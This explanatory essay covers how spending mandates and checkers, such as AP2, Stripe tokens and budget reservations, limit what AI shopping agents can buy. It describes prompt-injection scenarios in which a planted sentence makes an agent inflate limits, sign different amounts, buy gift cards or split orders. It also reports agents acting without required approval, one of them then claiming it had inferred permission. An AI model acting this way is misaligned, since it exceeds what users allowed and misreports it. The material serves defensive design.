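The fifth premise fails for a condition such as "comfortable shoes", but it can also fail for Ana's own conditions. A business that issues cards through Stripe can restrict purchases by country and by type of shop, but the control for individual merchants is in private preview, so the business has to request access before it can enforce a list of two named shops. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* also warns that tips and fees can arrive after a purchase and push spending over the limit.

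Part of the answer is to write limits that the checker can observe. If an amount may grow, the checker can reserve the highest possible charge, as Zhu and Wang do. If postage could add $10 to a $95 order, the wallet would reserve $105. This works only if the payment system refuses any charge above the reserved amount. Stripe's warning shows that card systems don't always do so.

### Two sub-agents with $200 each

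The argument also assumes a single running total. If Ana's agent divides the work, there may be several.

Suppose the agent starts a sub-agent for each of two shops and gives both a copy of the mandate with the total reduced to $200. Each copy is narrower than Ana's mandate. But if the checker keeps a separate total for each sub-agent, they can each spend $200, for a combined $400. The rule about adding conditions compares each copy with the original but doesn't add up the copies' limits.

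*AIP* (2026) describes a protocol that lets agents pass permissions to one another. The budget in each token is a ceiling for that token alone. The verifier checks that the budget isn't negative but doesn't track cumulative spending, so the software that runs the agents has to enforce the overall total.

One remedy is for the parent agent to split its budget, B. If it gives its sub-agents B₁ and B₂ and keeps R, then B₁ + B₂ + R ≤ B must hold. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for multi-agent systems, similarly requires that the budgets of all concurrent sub-agents add up to no more than the parent has left.

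Splitting can block purchases that Ana would allow. With $150 for each sub-agent, the first might buy shoes for $95 and then find $60 shorts at the same shop. The checker would refuse the shorts because they bring that sub-agent's spending to $155, even though the other sub-agent hasn't spent anything.

The other remedy is a shared counter, which counts both sub-agents' orders towards one total of $300. Each sub-agent can also have its own lower limit. The shorts would then go through if the first sub-agent's limit were $200. Macaroons suit this arrangement because both copies carry the same identifier. The disadvantage is that every order has to reach the counter before the checker can accept it.

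*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, combines the two remedies. It reserves a sub-agent's limits out of the parent's remaining budget and also deducts each of the sub-agent's purchases from the parent's budget, so together the parent and everything below it stay within the original limit.

### Two $80 orders at the same moment

Simultaneous orders can exceed the limit even when each sub-agent has a sensible budget. Suppose the agents have spent $220 and then submit two $80 orders at once, to two checkers that don't share a total. Each checker calculates 220 + 80 = 300 and accepts its order, so spending reaches $380.

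A shared total doesn't prevent this if both checkers read $220 before either records its order. In Stripe's card system, for example, spending totals are "best-effort" and can lag behind purchases by up to 30 seconds, so orders placed within that gap may not count against each other.

The checker can avoid the problem by reserving the money before it allows the payment. Let R now be the amount reserved for unfinished payments. The new condition is S + R + p ≤ B, and the checker must test it and increase R in one indivisible step, so that no other order can be checked between the test and the increase.

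| | Separate totals | One total with reservations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the two orders | $220 spent, according to both checkers | $220 spent, $0 reserved |
| First $80 order | 220 + 80 = 300, accepted | 220 + 0 + 80 = 300, accepted |
| Second $80 order | 220 + 80 = 300, accepted | 220 + 80 + 80 = 380, refused |
| Final spending | $380 | $300 |

The checker also needs a rule for when to release a reservation. Zhu and Wang show how a reasonable-looking rule goes wrong. A coordinator may make two payments and allocates one each to workers A and B. The following then happens:

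1. B makes its payment.
2. A reserves its payment and sends it, but the reply gets lost.
3. The coordinator waits, decides that A has failed and takes the unused payment back.
4. B receives the returned payment and makes it.
5. A's original payment goes through after all.

The workers have made three payments with permission for two, although each step looked sensible at the time.

Zhu and Wang's protocol never releases money just because time has passed. Every unit of the budget is available, in transit between agents, reserved, quarantined, committed or forfeited, and the six amounts always add up to the budget the person issued. A payment with an unknown outcome stays in quarantine until trustworthy evidence settles the outcome or the system writes the amount off. If a shop never answered about an $80 order, Ana's agent might be unable to use that $80 again, even though nobody had charged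 her, but she could still approve a new mandate.

Zhu and Wang also prove that checkers without a connection can't safely share the same unspent money. Suppose $80 remains and the connection between two checkers fails. Neither can detect whether the other has just accepted an order, so if each is allowed to accept an $80 order, both may do so. The system therefore has to divide the money in advance. It could assign all $80 to one checker or $40 to each, but with an even split neither could accept an $80 order.

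The technique is much older than AI agents. Zhu and Wang credit the idea to database designers, whose "escrow" method and "bounded counters" give each copy of a database its own share of a limited quantity.

### Children, but never oneself

L3M applies these rules to a whole tree of agents. An agent may issue grants to its children but never to itself. The designers derive this from a broader principle that the party proposing an action should never authorise it.

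To start a child agent, an agent asks L3M for a grant on the child's behalf. L3M reads the parent's grant from a record that the parent can't edit and accepts the request only if it stays within that grant. Otherwise, it refuses the request rather than trimming it to fit. If a wallet did the same, it would refuse a request for $350 for a child agent from a parent with $300. The parent would have to ask again for $300 or less, and the wallet's records would show the refusal, whether the first request was mistaken or hostile.

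*Bounded Agents* (2026) also relies on the surrounding software to narrow permissions. At each hand-over, the software gives the new agent only the permissions that its role requires and that the previous party already had, and it never raises the budget ceiling.

L3M treats a budget as a loan. It counts calls to the model, not dollars, but the arithmetic is the same. After a parent lends to several children, their limits plus the parent's remaining budget can't exceed the parent's original limit:

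sum of the children's limits + the parent's remaining budget ≤ the parent's limit

An agent with Ana's $300 could lend $120 to one child agent and $100 to another, and keep $80. When a child finishes and L3M retires it, the loan returns to the parent.

The designers proved this inequality for one batch of loans. They say that extending the proof to a whole run, with later loans and repayments, would need a further step. Their theorem about permissions covers the whole tree, except that each agent may also give its children access to its own work files and mailbox, which the grant at the top doesn't list. A descendant can therefore have access that the first grant doesn't include, and the designers give an example.

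The theorem also does not apply when a human issues a new grant further down the tree, because nothing limits what the human may give. Under this exception, Ana can approve a larger mandate herself.

L3M lets an agent pass on part of what it holds without asking a human. *AESP* requires the human to sign the certificate and policy of every sub-agent, and a parent agent can't approve a sub-agent's request. Under *AESP*, Ana would know about every agent that spends her money, but she would have to read ten policies if her agent needed ten helpers.

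## How a person sets the limits

Software can ensure that only Ana widens her mandate, but it can't choose the limits for her. She may start with "get me running shoes, not too expensive", which is too vague for software to check a purchase against. Someone has to decide the maximum price, which shops are allowed and when the search ends, and in AP2 an AI model makes the first attempt.

### From a sentence to conditions

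AP2 puts limits on shops and items in a *Checkout Mandate* and limits on the money in a *Payment Mandate*. If Ana won't be present when the agent buys, she approves an "open" version of each, which contains conditions instead of a finished order.

| Ana's words | Condition a checker can test | What somebody had to assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "running shoes" | One item from a list of acceptable products | Her size, which models suit her, and that one pair is enough |
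| "not too expensive" | At most $120 per order | The figure, and whether it includes postage |
| (nothing) | Shop A or shop B | Where she is happy to buy |
| (nothing) | At most $300 in total | Whether she will also want socks or shorts |
| (nothing) | Payment before the end of the month | How long she is willing to wait |

Three of the five conditions have no basis in her sentence, and the other two depend on guesses about it.

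Even after a person agrees to a limit, software can record or read it incorrectly. The payment mandate's definition gives the maximum per order in cents, so $120 becomes 12000, but an example on the same page gives a maximum of 100.50. If one program wrote 12000 and another read it as dollars, Ana's limit would be $12,000. Dates can be misread too. An example in the same document ends at 23:59:59 UTC on 30 April, which is late afternoon in California. The trusted surface should therefore show Ana the amount and the local time that the checker will apply.

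### What each limit bounds

| Limit | What it bounds | What gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per order | The loss from one bad order | Repeated orders, or a $180 purchase split into two of $90 |
| Total | The loss over the life of the mandate | $300 of things she doesn't want, perhaps all on the first day |
| Shops | Who receives the money | Anything else those shops sell |
| Items | Which products the agent can buy | A poor price for the right product |
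| Expiry | How long the agent can buy | Purchases she stopped wanting before that date |
| Repetition | How often the agent can buy | A price that rises as far as the order limit |
| Asking above an amount | What the agent can buy alone | Cheaper orders, and expensive ones she approves without reading |

A list of shops isn't enough, because shops may sell gift cards. A $100 gift card from one of Ana's shops meets all four of her conditions (order, shop, date and total). Anyone who has the code can then spend it without a mandate, so an attacker who controls the agent could turn her shoe money into something close to cash.

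A list of items would stop this, but it is the hardest limit to write. The example in AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows one product, a gold limited-edition trainer in a women's size 9, from one shop. That works if Ana knows which shoe she wants. If she only wants "running shoes", the list needs an entry for every acceptable model, and it will leave out any model a shop adds next week. Under AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a shop can call the person back to confirm when the request doesn't name a specific product.

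Repetition limits suit regular purchases. In AP2, the person can choose a frequency, from on demand to once a year, and a maximum number of purchases. If Ana allowed one order a month for a year at up to $120 each, the agent could spend up to $1,440, unless she also set a lower total using AP2's separate budget limit.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that a mandate expire after the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task. The mandates in the examples last one hour. That is long enough to buy shoes that are in stock, but an agent waiting for a price to drop may need a month.

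### Who drafts the mandate

In AP2, the agent writes a proposed mandate, and a trusted surface displays it for the person to approve. The agent then receives the signed mandate. The specification does not prescribe how the agent works out what the person wants, but it requires the agent to repeat back its interpretation of what to buy before it acts in the person's absence. The trusted surface must not contain a language model. The company that provides the agent may run the surface, as long as the agent can't use the signing key without going through it.

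This arrangement lets the model propose higher limits than the task needs. For a $95 pair of shoes, it could draft a mandate for $250 per order and $1,000 in total. A wide mandate makes the agent's work easier because the checker will refuse fewer orders. The protocol doesn't flag the figures as excessive. Ana can lower them, but she starts from the agent's numbers instead of her own. If the agent browsed shops before it wrote the draft, a sentence planted on one of their pages may also have influenced the figures.

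The agent could reduce this risk by drafting the mandate from Ana's message alone, before it opens a shop's page. Luitel (2026) suggests in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that the provider keep the original request alongside the structured version the person approved. If the two differ, investigators can find the mistake afterwards. Ana could find it sooner if the trusted surface showed her both versions.

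A person can also set the limits by filling in a form. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Some offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never". Others, such as Progent, accept structured rules about what an agent may do. In six systems, people write the rules in plain language, and in another five, a model predicts them from the user's request or the context. The researchers found no system that fully combined little effort for the user, formally defined rules and deterministic enforcement.

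Ana's money limits suit a form because they are two amounts, two shops and a date. She would also know that she had set the $120 limit herself. A form works less well for "running shoes", because she would have to pick products from a catalogue or leave the field blank.

Conditions are optional in AP2, and the checker evaluates only those in the mandate, so a blank field sets no limit. A more cautious form would fill blank fields with narrow defaults, such as one order, one day and a total equal to the order limit, and would require at least one named shop. Ana would then sometimes have to widen her mandate, but she will notice when the checker refuses an order she wanted, while she may not notice that a limit is too generous until somebody uses it.

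### How often models get the rules wrong

Researchers have tested how well models turn plain language into enforceable rules, mostly rules for workplaces and software. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) points out that this is difficult partly because the original text is often ambiguous. It also notes that several earlier systems ignored the purpose behind a rule. A mandate that omits purpose can't distinguish shoes for Ana's running from shoes that someone else plans to resell.

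AI agents can now quickly turn written policies into rules that run. In *ActPlane* (2026), they translated 607 policies, most of them simple in structure, into 1,283 lines of rules in 34 minutes. A compiler could catch syntax errors, but a rule can compile and still mean the wrong thing, so *ActPlane* also had two models cross-check every policy and people review 100 of them.

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) examined the errors that remain once the format is right. It used back-translation, which turns the finished rules back into ordinary language so software can compare them with the original. Of 31 remaining errors, 18 recorded a stated permission or duty merely as one thing belonging to another, and the check found 17 of those. In the errors it missed, the rule had lost a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close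 to the original wording. A draft of Ana's mandate that left out only "$300 in total" would still read well despite containing this kind of error.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested ten versions of an airline's policy, all translated by a model, on tasks that weren't used in the translation. Three versions got the full score. Two tried to detect a customer's reason for cancelling but didn't recognise the phrasing in one of the tasks.

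The system must also decide which of a user's rules applies to an action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model read the descriptions of 120 software tools and label what each could do, such as spend money or delete something. Yan then simulated rules that forbade each type of action. With these labels, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When Yan sent uncertain cases to the user, misses fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. Yan chose many of the tools because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, so error rates might be lower for everyday tools. But none of the descriptions were deliberately misleading, and a dishonest seller would have reason to write ones that are. Yan concludes that the model isn't reliable enough to serve as a security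 boundary on its own.

None of these experiments measured the error rate for shopping mandates like Ana's. Hers has only a handful of fields, so it should be easier to translate than an airline's policy, and easier for her to check. The experiments do suggest that Ana should look for missing conditions when she reads the draft, since these are harder to notice than a wrong figure that appears on the screen. A trusted surface could help by listing every kind of limit and printing "no limit" beside the empty ones.

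### Between approval and purchase

Even an accurate mandate can go out of date. In *Problem Statement*, Yossif (2026) distinguishes between when a person grants permission (T0) and when the agent acts (T1). Yossif submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, but the IETF has not endorsed it. The draft describes a problem without proposing a mechanism.

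At T1, according to Yossif, an agent's credentials and open session show that somebody once let it act, but not that this particular purchase, at this price and from this shop, falls within what the person signed. For example, OAuth, the standard that many websites use to give other software access to an account, uses permissions called scopes, each of which covers a class of operations. A scope that allows purchases doesn't distinguish a $95 order from a $950 one.

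In Luitel's example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders it anyway. The instruction not to buy stays in the AI company's systems, so the shop never receives it. The shop accepts the order because, weeks earlier, the user had given the application general access to their account, including checkout.

A signed mandate closes much of this gap, because a checker can compare the purchase at T1 with the conditions from T0. But the mandate can't show that Ana still wants the shoes when the agent buys them. Suppose she approves the mandate on the 3rd, injures her knee on the 10th and forgets about the agent, which finds a good pair on the 12th. The price, shop and date all meet her conditions, so the checker accepts the order. Yossif's list of hazards includes a version of this, in which someone reuses a mandate for an action that the person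 who signed it has since had reason to disallow.

A shorter expiry leaves less time for Ana's wishes to change. Asking her at T1 would show whether they had, but Yossif objects that requiring a human decision for every action defeats the purpose of delegation, since an agent can carry out thousands of actions. This objection is strong for a company's purchasing system but weaker for Ana, whose $300 will cover three or four orders.

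### Approving every purchase

When Ana approves each purchase individually, she sees the actual shoes, their colour and the final price with postage. She can apply standards that no checker can test, such as whether the shoes look comfortable. She also doesn't need to predict what she will want.

On the other hand, she has to be available. AP2's documentation gives the example of buying shoes when their price drops below $100, which might happen while she is asleep. She also has to pay attention each time, and studies of other kinds of agents suggest that people often don't.

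In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), researchers questioned 16 people who used AI agents. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. The user's review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the agent had acted with automatic approval. Some users had switched the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. Because the study looked at reported problems, its figures can't show how often automatic approval causes one.

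*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness and delivery pressure rather than growing trust. A wallet might similarly offer to stop asking Ana for approval after she approves ten orders, even though she may have approved them because she was tired or rushed.

An approval prompt may also fail to appear. When Michael and Roesner tested commercial agents in May and June 2026, they set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval". Claude still created an email draft without asking, and later claimed it had inferred permission from their request.

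Yan's main experiment compared approval with rules set in advance. In August 2026, 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond anything the person had asked for. One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. A second group of 44 saw only the actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven unrequested ones. The remaining 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories, such as spending money, and then decided the cases that those rules left to them.

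The group with its own rules stopped fewer of the unrequested actions. After adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points below that of the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points below that of the group with the model's help, but this difference did not remain statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Two of the unrequested actions were small purchases:

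| Unrequested purchase | Approved by people who decided on every action | Approved by people with a model's help | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |

This is weak evidence against standing mandates, because the rules in the experiment had little in common with Ana's. Participants couldn't enter an amount or a shop. They had one rule for all spending, and 31 of 35 chose "ask", which left every purchase to be decided later. Across all categories, participants themselves approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when people postpone a decision than of how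 numerical limits work. Yan suggests that more specific rules, such as ones based on amount or recipient, might make it easier to decide in advance.

Even the people who decided on every action approved about 40% of the unrequested ones, so the results don't show that individual approval is safe either. Participants in all three groups also said they felt in control, including those who let the most unrequested actions through. No real money was at stake, which may have made participants less careful than Ana would be with her own card.

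When companies survey consumers, few favour letting an agent buy alone. Mastercard's *Encoding trust* (2026) reports a survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries, which it credits to Accenture. Only 9% were open to an agent that buys independently within guardrails set by the consumer, which describes a standing mandate fairly well. Two milder forms of delegation drew 32% and 74%. Mastercard sells technology meant to increase trust in such purchases, so it has an interest in showing this gap. People's answers may also depend on the guardrails they imagine, and someone who rejects the general idea might let an agent buy $20 of groceries a week.

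In the survey, most people say they don't want an agent to spend without them, but in the experiments many approve what it proposes once it asks. Ana places only three or four orders a month, so approving each one takes little effort and fatigue is unlikely to be the main problem. The case for a standing mandate is stronger for weekly groceries or an offer that lasts ten minutes.

### Asking above a threshold

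Yossif distinguishes hard limits, which the agent may never cross, from escalating limits, above which the person decides. Ana could also use both, keeping $120 as her hard limit per order and requiring the agent to ask her before placing an order above some lower amount.

The spending threshold determines how often the agent asks for approval. Suppose it finds shoes for $110, a jacket for $95 and shorts for $60. If it must ask above $50, Ana approves every order and gains nothing from her mandate. If it must ask above $115, it never asks. With a threshold of $100, it asks only about the shoes. Yossif warns that a badly chosen boundary can make the hard limits the only real protection or leave the person approving every action again.

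AP2's list of payment limits doesn't include such a threshold. Other developers may define new kinds of limit, but AP2's checkers refuse conditions they don't recognise, so a shop or payment company with older software would turn down an order from Ana containing one. She can get much the same effect without a new limit by approving a standing mandate for orders up to $100 and signing for anything more expensive herself, with the finished order in front of her.

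The wallet's software should decide when to ask the person for approval, because it only has to compare the price with a limit, such as $100, while models are less dependable when they lack permission. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested whether models from five families would act or ask first under a written policy. When the policy already gave permission, they responded correctly in about 90% of 250 trials. When it didn't, accuracy fell to 79.6% or 64.8%, depending on how strictly the researchers scored the models' questions.

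An agent could still avoid the question by splitting a $110 order for two shirts into two orders of $55. The wallet can counter this by adding up a day's orders from the same shop before it applies the threshold. That would sometimes interrupt Ana over two unrelated small purchases.

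## How a purchase is checked against the mandate

Once Ana has approved her limits, software has to compare each order with them before any money moves. In the examples so far, a single checker run by her wallet did this. AP2, whose version 0.2 came out in 2026, divides the job among several parties, most of which see only part of the order.

### Who takes part

AP2 defines five roles, and one company can fill several of them.

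| Role | In Ana's case | Task | May it use a language model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping agent | Her browser agent | Fills the basket and presents the mandates | Yes, AP2 expects it to |
| Trusted surface | The approval screen on her phone | Shows her the mandate and signs it once she agrees | No |
| Credential provider | Her wallet | Checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token | Yes |
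| Merchant | Shop A | Signs the order and checks the checkout mandate | Yes |
| Merchant payment processor | The company that handles Shop A's card payments | Checks that the token belongs to this order | Yes |

Wherever AP2 requires a role to validate something, deterministic code has to do it. A shop may use a model to answer the agent's questions, but a "yes" in the last column doesn't let a model approve a payment.

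AP2 covers only approval and payment. The agent and the shop need a second protocol, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), for catalogue searches and filling the basket. The agent then exchanges data with the shop's server instead of clicking through its pages.

### From approval to receipt

The open mandates contain Ana's conditions, and a closed mandate describes one order. If Ana is present at the checkout, she approves the closed mandates herself. Otherwise, the agent writes them, and they have to meet the conditions she approved in advance.

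The agent signs those closed mandates with its own secret key, and Ana's open mandate specifies the matching public key. A thief who copies her mandate therefore can't use it without the agent's secret key, whereas anyone who copies a plain macaroon can spend with it.

Suppose Ana approves her mandates on the 1st, and on the 12th the agent finds shoes at Shop A for $95 including postage. The purchase then goes through the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

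1. The shop writes down the order (one pair, her size, $95) and signs it.
2. The agent picks the open mandates that fit, writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, and signs both.
3. It sends the open and closed payment mandates to Ana's wallet. The wallet checks the signatures and the limits, then issues a payment token, sometimes with the card network's help.
4. The agent sends the shop this token and the open and closed checkout mandates.
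5. The shop compares the closed mandate with the current basket, checks Ana's conditions and starts the payment.
6. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
7. The processor sends a signed payment receipt to the agent, the wallet and the card network. The shop sends the agent a signed checkout receipt.

A hash, a short code that software computes from a text, ties the payment to the basket. Even a small change to the text produces a different code. Both closed mandates contain the hash of the shop's signed order. If the agent obtained a token for one pair and then added a second pair to the basket, the shop would sign a new order with a new hash, and the old mandates would no longer match it.

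The hash also lets the wallet approve the payment without seeing what Ana bought. But a shop has a limited catalogue, so the wallet company could hash every likely order and look for a match. AP2 therefore requires the shop to sign with a method that adds randomness, so identical orders get different hashes. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) describes the shop's side of the protocol, and the current version of UCP specifies ECDSA as the required method.

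Each receipt records the result and the hash of the closed mandate, along with an order or payment number if the order succeeded or an error code if it was refused. Together, the receipts and mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute.

### The wallet checks the money and the shop checks the goods

Because the payment mandate goes to Ana's wallet and the checkout mandate to the shop, only the shop checks any list of acceptable products.

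The product check is a weak point because the shop runs it and profits from the sale. A dishonest shop working with a hijacked agent could put a gift card in the order and skip the check. The wallet would receive only the name of a permitted shop, the $95 total and a hash, so it would not detect the gift card. Ana's spending limits would still cap her loss, and she could show afterwards that the purchase didn't match her mandate if the shop had recorded the item truthfully.

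AP2's product list fits Ana's plans badly because it needs an entry for every acceptable model and the basket must contain exactly the quantities listed. The agent also can't spread one list over several orders, so if Ana listed one pair of shoes and one pair of socks, a basket with only the shoes would fail.

She would need two checkout mandates to buy shoes at one shop and shorts at the other. AP2 ties each payment mandate to one open checkout mandate, so she would also need two payment mandates with separate budgets. To keep a single $300 total across both shops, she would have to leave out the product list and limit only the shops and the amount spent.

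### Why an unknown limit must fail

Suppose Ana's wallet offers a limit called "no gift cards", but Shop A's software is too old to recognise it. AP2 requires the shop to treat the unknown limit as failed.

If the shop ignored the limit instead, it would widen the mandate by accepting gift cards that Ana had excluded. A hijacked agent could then look for whichever of her shops had the oldest software.

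The disadvantage is that shops will sometimes refuse harmless orders. AP2 reduces this problem with an error code, `unresolved_constraint`, for limits that the checker doesn't recognise or can't evaluate. The shop or wallet can use this code to bring Ana back so that she can approve the finished order herself. An order that the mandate doesn't allow gets the code `invalid_mandate`, which is final.

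A limit can also go unchecked because the agent hides it. For privacy, the agent shows each checker only the parts of a mandate that the checker needs. For example, Shop A can confirm that it is on Ana's list without learning the name of Shop B. An IETF draft that defines the signature format for AP2's mandates also gives this use as an example.

The agent can safely hide names on a list of permitted shops, because a purchase from a hidden shop fails the check. Hiding a whole limit would be dangerous, because the checker couldn't enforce it. In AP2's examples, the agent can hide entries in a list but not the limit itself. The specification is less clear, since it also states that checkers receive only the "relevant" constraints. A checker shouldn't let the agent decide that the $120 maximum is irrelevant.

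### Every model is a possible attacker

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that developers cannot currently prevent prompt injection, so it treats every model and agent as a potential attacker, including Ana's own agent.

The trusted surface is not allowed to contain a model because the wallet and the shop can verify that the surface signed a limit of $120, but they can't check what Ana saw on her screen. The agent may have read shop pages before drafting the mandate, so a sentence planted on one of them could reach the surface inside a product name. A model that read it might display $120 and sign $1,200. Ordinary code that prints the fields it is about to sign would show the planted sentence as text without acting on it.

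Either Ana's own key or the agent provider's key can sign the mandate. In the first case, an outside issuer such as her bank gives her a digital credential, and a key bound to that credential signs the mandate. She could then use many agents without the shop having to know each provider. In the second case, the provider signs with its own key after she taps "approve". This is simpler to set up, but every shop has to decide which providers it trusts to have asked her.

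A stolen payment mandate can't be used for another basket, because the hash won't match. The wallet releases a payment token only after verifying a closed payment mandate, which binds the token to one order.

AP2's designers claim that the limits strictly bound the worst case, but they don't claim that they can stop a planted sentence from steering the agent towards a bad pair of shoes. The limits bound how much money Ana can lose only if someone counts the orders.

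### Who keeps count

Suppose Ana signs a simpler mandate for one pair of shoes, at most $120, from either shop. A hijacked agent gets a signed order for $95 from Shop A and another for $110 from Shop B. It then signs closed mandates for both under the same open mandate. Each order meets every limit, and neither shop knows about the other's order. Ana would pay $205 for two pairs, although she approved only one.

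AP2 forbids the shopping agent from presenting the open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that a checker rejected the previous attempt. The security document assigns this duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which means the model, even though the same document classes the model as a possible attacker.

That wording may be a mistake, because AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests that deterministic code should check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. But the wording was still in a copy of AP2's full documentation indexed on 25 August 2026.

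If the provider builds such code and keeps the key away from the model, the model can't sign the second order. But Ana's wallet can't verify from a valid signature that the provider did both.

The wallet, the card network and the processor could also stop the second order by refusing overlapping mandates or cancelling tokens they have already issued, but AP2 does not require them to do either.

Ana's $300 total is better protected, at least in AP2's specification. The budget limit's definition requires a running total but doesn't say which company must keep it. But the wallet must evaluate every limit in the payment mandate, and it can't evaluate this one without a total. If the wallet doesn't keep a total, it should return `unresolved_constraint`, and Ana would have to approve the order herself.

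The wallet is also the best place to keep the running total because it issues the token for every order, while a shop's processor may see only that shop's sales. If Ana's mandate allowed cards from two wallets, each wallet could keep its own total and accept $300 of orders. She can prevent this by adding another AP2 limit, which names the permitted cards, and listing only one. The wallet must reserve the money before it issues a token, so that two simultaneous orders can't both use the last $80.

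The same mechanism can protect the simpler mandate. If Ana adds a budget of $120 and a maximum of one purchase, the wallet has to keep count and would refuse the $110 order after the $95 one.

AP2's rule for the maximum number of purchases is ambiguous, though. An order passes if the "current occurrences" do not exceed the maximum. If the wallet includes the new order in that count, a maximum of one allows one purchase. If it counts only earlier orders, a second order also passes, because the count is still one. The $120 budget would stop the $110 order but not a second $50 pair after the first.

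The main specification also conflicts with the limits meant for repeated purchases. Read literally, it lets the agent present an open mandate again only after a rejection, so Ana's agent couldn't place a second order after a successful first one, even though AP2's recurrence limit exists to allow this. Under AP2, the agent is also supposed to reduce what remains of the mandate after each success, which is another task that her wallet should perform.

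### Dollars or cents

A running total is also useless if two programs use different units for it. AP2's maximum per order mixes cents and decimals, so a program that followed the definition strictly would reject AP2's own example. The budget is worse because its definition gives no unit, and its example is 1000.00. Elsewhere in the documentation, the same pair of shoes costs 199.0 in the shop's order and 19900 in the payment mandate.

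The copy indexed on 25 August 2026 still contained these inconsistencies. Their effect on Ana depends on which program makes the mistake:

| Limit | Number in the mandate | How the checker reads it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $120 per order | 120.00 | 120 cents | It refuses every order above $1.20 |
| $300 in total | 300.00 | 300 cents | It refuses the first $95 order |
| $300 in total | 30000 | 30,000 dollars | The card's $5,000 becomes the real limit |

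Ana would notice the first two mistakes at once because the agent couldn't buy anything. She could miss the third for weeks because each order would look normal if the checker read her $120 maximum correctly.

Developers can prevent this by putting the unit in the field name, for example `max_cents`, and rejecting any number with a decimal point. They should also test a mandate with an order just above each limit, since a small permitted order would go through even if the limit were a hundred times too high.

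### Verifiable Intent and the move to FIDO

Mastercard has developed a similar record, called Verifiable Intent, with Google. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez (2026), announced it on 5 March in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*. He describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised, and says it will become part of Agent Pay, Mastercard's system for purchases by agents.

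The record has three signed layers, which form a chain from the card issuer to the user to the agent, as Pico (2026) explains. For Ana, the chain would work as follows:

1. Her bank signs a credential that links her to her card. According to the website Legal Context Protocol, this credential lasts about a year.
2. Ana signs her instructions, including limits such as the amount.
3. The agent signs for the particular purchase.

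Ana's layer roughly corresponds to AP2's open mandate, and the agent's layer to the closed mandate. The bank's layer is similar to having an outside issuer give Ana her credential. It lets a shop check that the person who set the limits is the cardholder, without relying on the agent's provider.

According to Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, AP2 standardises how companies define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent standardises how they prove it. But AP2's mandates are already signed and checkable, so the two overlap considerably. Verifiable Intent can also work with protocols other than AP2.

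Pico calls Verifiable Intent enterprise infrastructure rather than a prototype, but Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, the project's own introduction, labels it a draft, version 0.1. Even good signatures prove only what Ana approved and what the agent signed, so a wallet would still have to add up her orders.

Google and Mastercard have both handed their work to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys. Work on AP2's core specification will continue there, in the Payments Technical Working Group, according to Kaushik. He wants to prevent companies from interpreting the same consent or limit differently. The confusion over cents and the question of who keeps the total are both problems of this kind. A shared standard could settle them, but until it does, two companies can both follow AP2 and still disagree about Ana's budget.

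### Shops that accept only ordinary payments

Most shops that a browser agent visits have a form for a card number but no place to submit a mandate. AP2 has an error code for shops that don't support mandates, but an ordinary website won't return it.

If a shop does support AP2 and has agreed with the agent to use mandates for a session, UCP requires any attempt to complete the order without them to fail. But the rule covers only that session, so it doesn't stop the agent from using a card that Ana has stored on the shop's normal website.

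A limited payment token can enforce some of Ana's conditions without a mandate. Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens are one example. The company that operates the agent asks Stripe for a token based on Ana's saved card, and sets the seller, the maximum amount and the expiry time. In simplified form, the request for her $95 shoes contains:

```
card:        Ana's saved card
seller:      Shop A
currency:    usd
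max_amount:  9500
expires_at:  15 minutes from now
```

The shop then charges the token through Stripe much as it would charge a card. Stripe refuses the charge if it comes from another seller, exceeds $95 or arrives too late. The shop has to accept these tokens, but it doesn't need software to read mandates, and it never receives Ana's full card number.

The operator chooses these limits, and Stripe enforces whatever it receives. If the model could call the function that creates tokens, a planted sentence could make it request one for $5,000. The model should therefore be able only to ask for a payment, while a separate payment service creates the token:

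1. The agent fills the basket and reports a total of $95 at Shop A.
2. The payment service checks the shop, the amount, the date and the running total against Ana's mandate.
3. It reserves $95 of her budget.
4. It requests the token with a secret key that the model can't read, and takes the seller's identifier from the mandate instead of from the model.
5. It passes the token to the shop's checkout.

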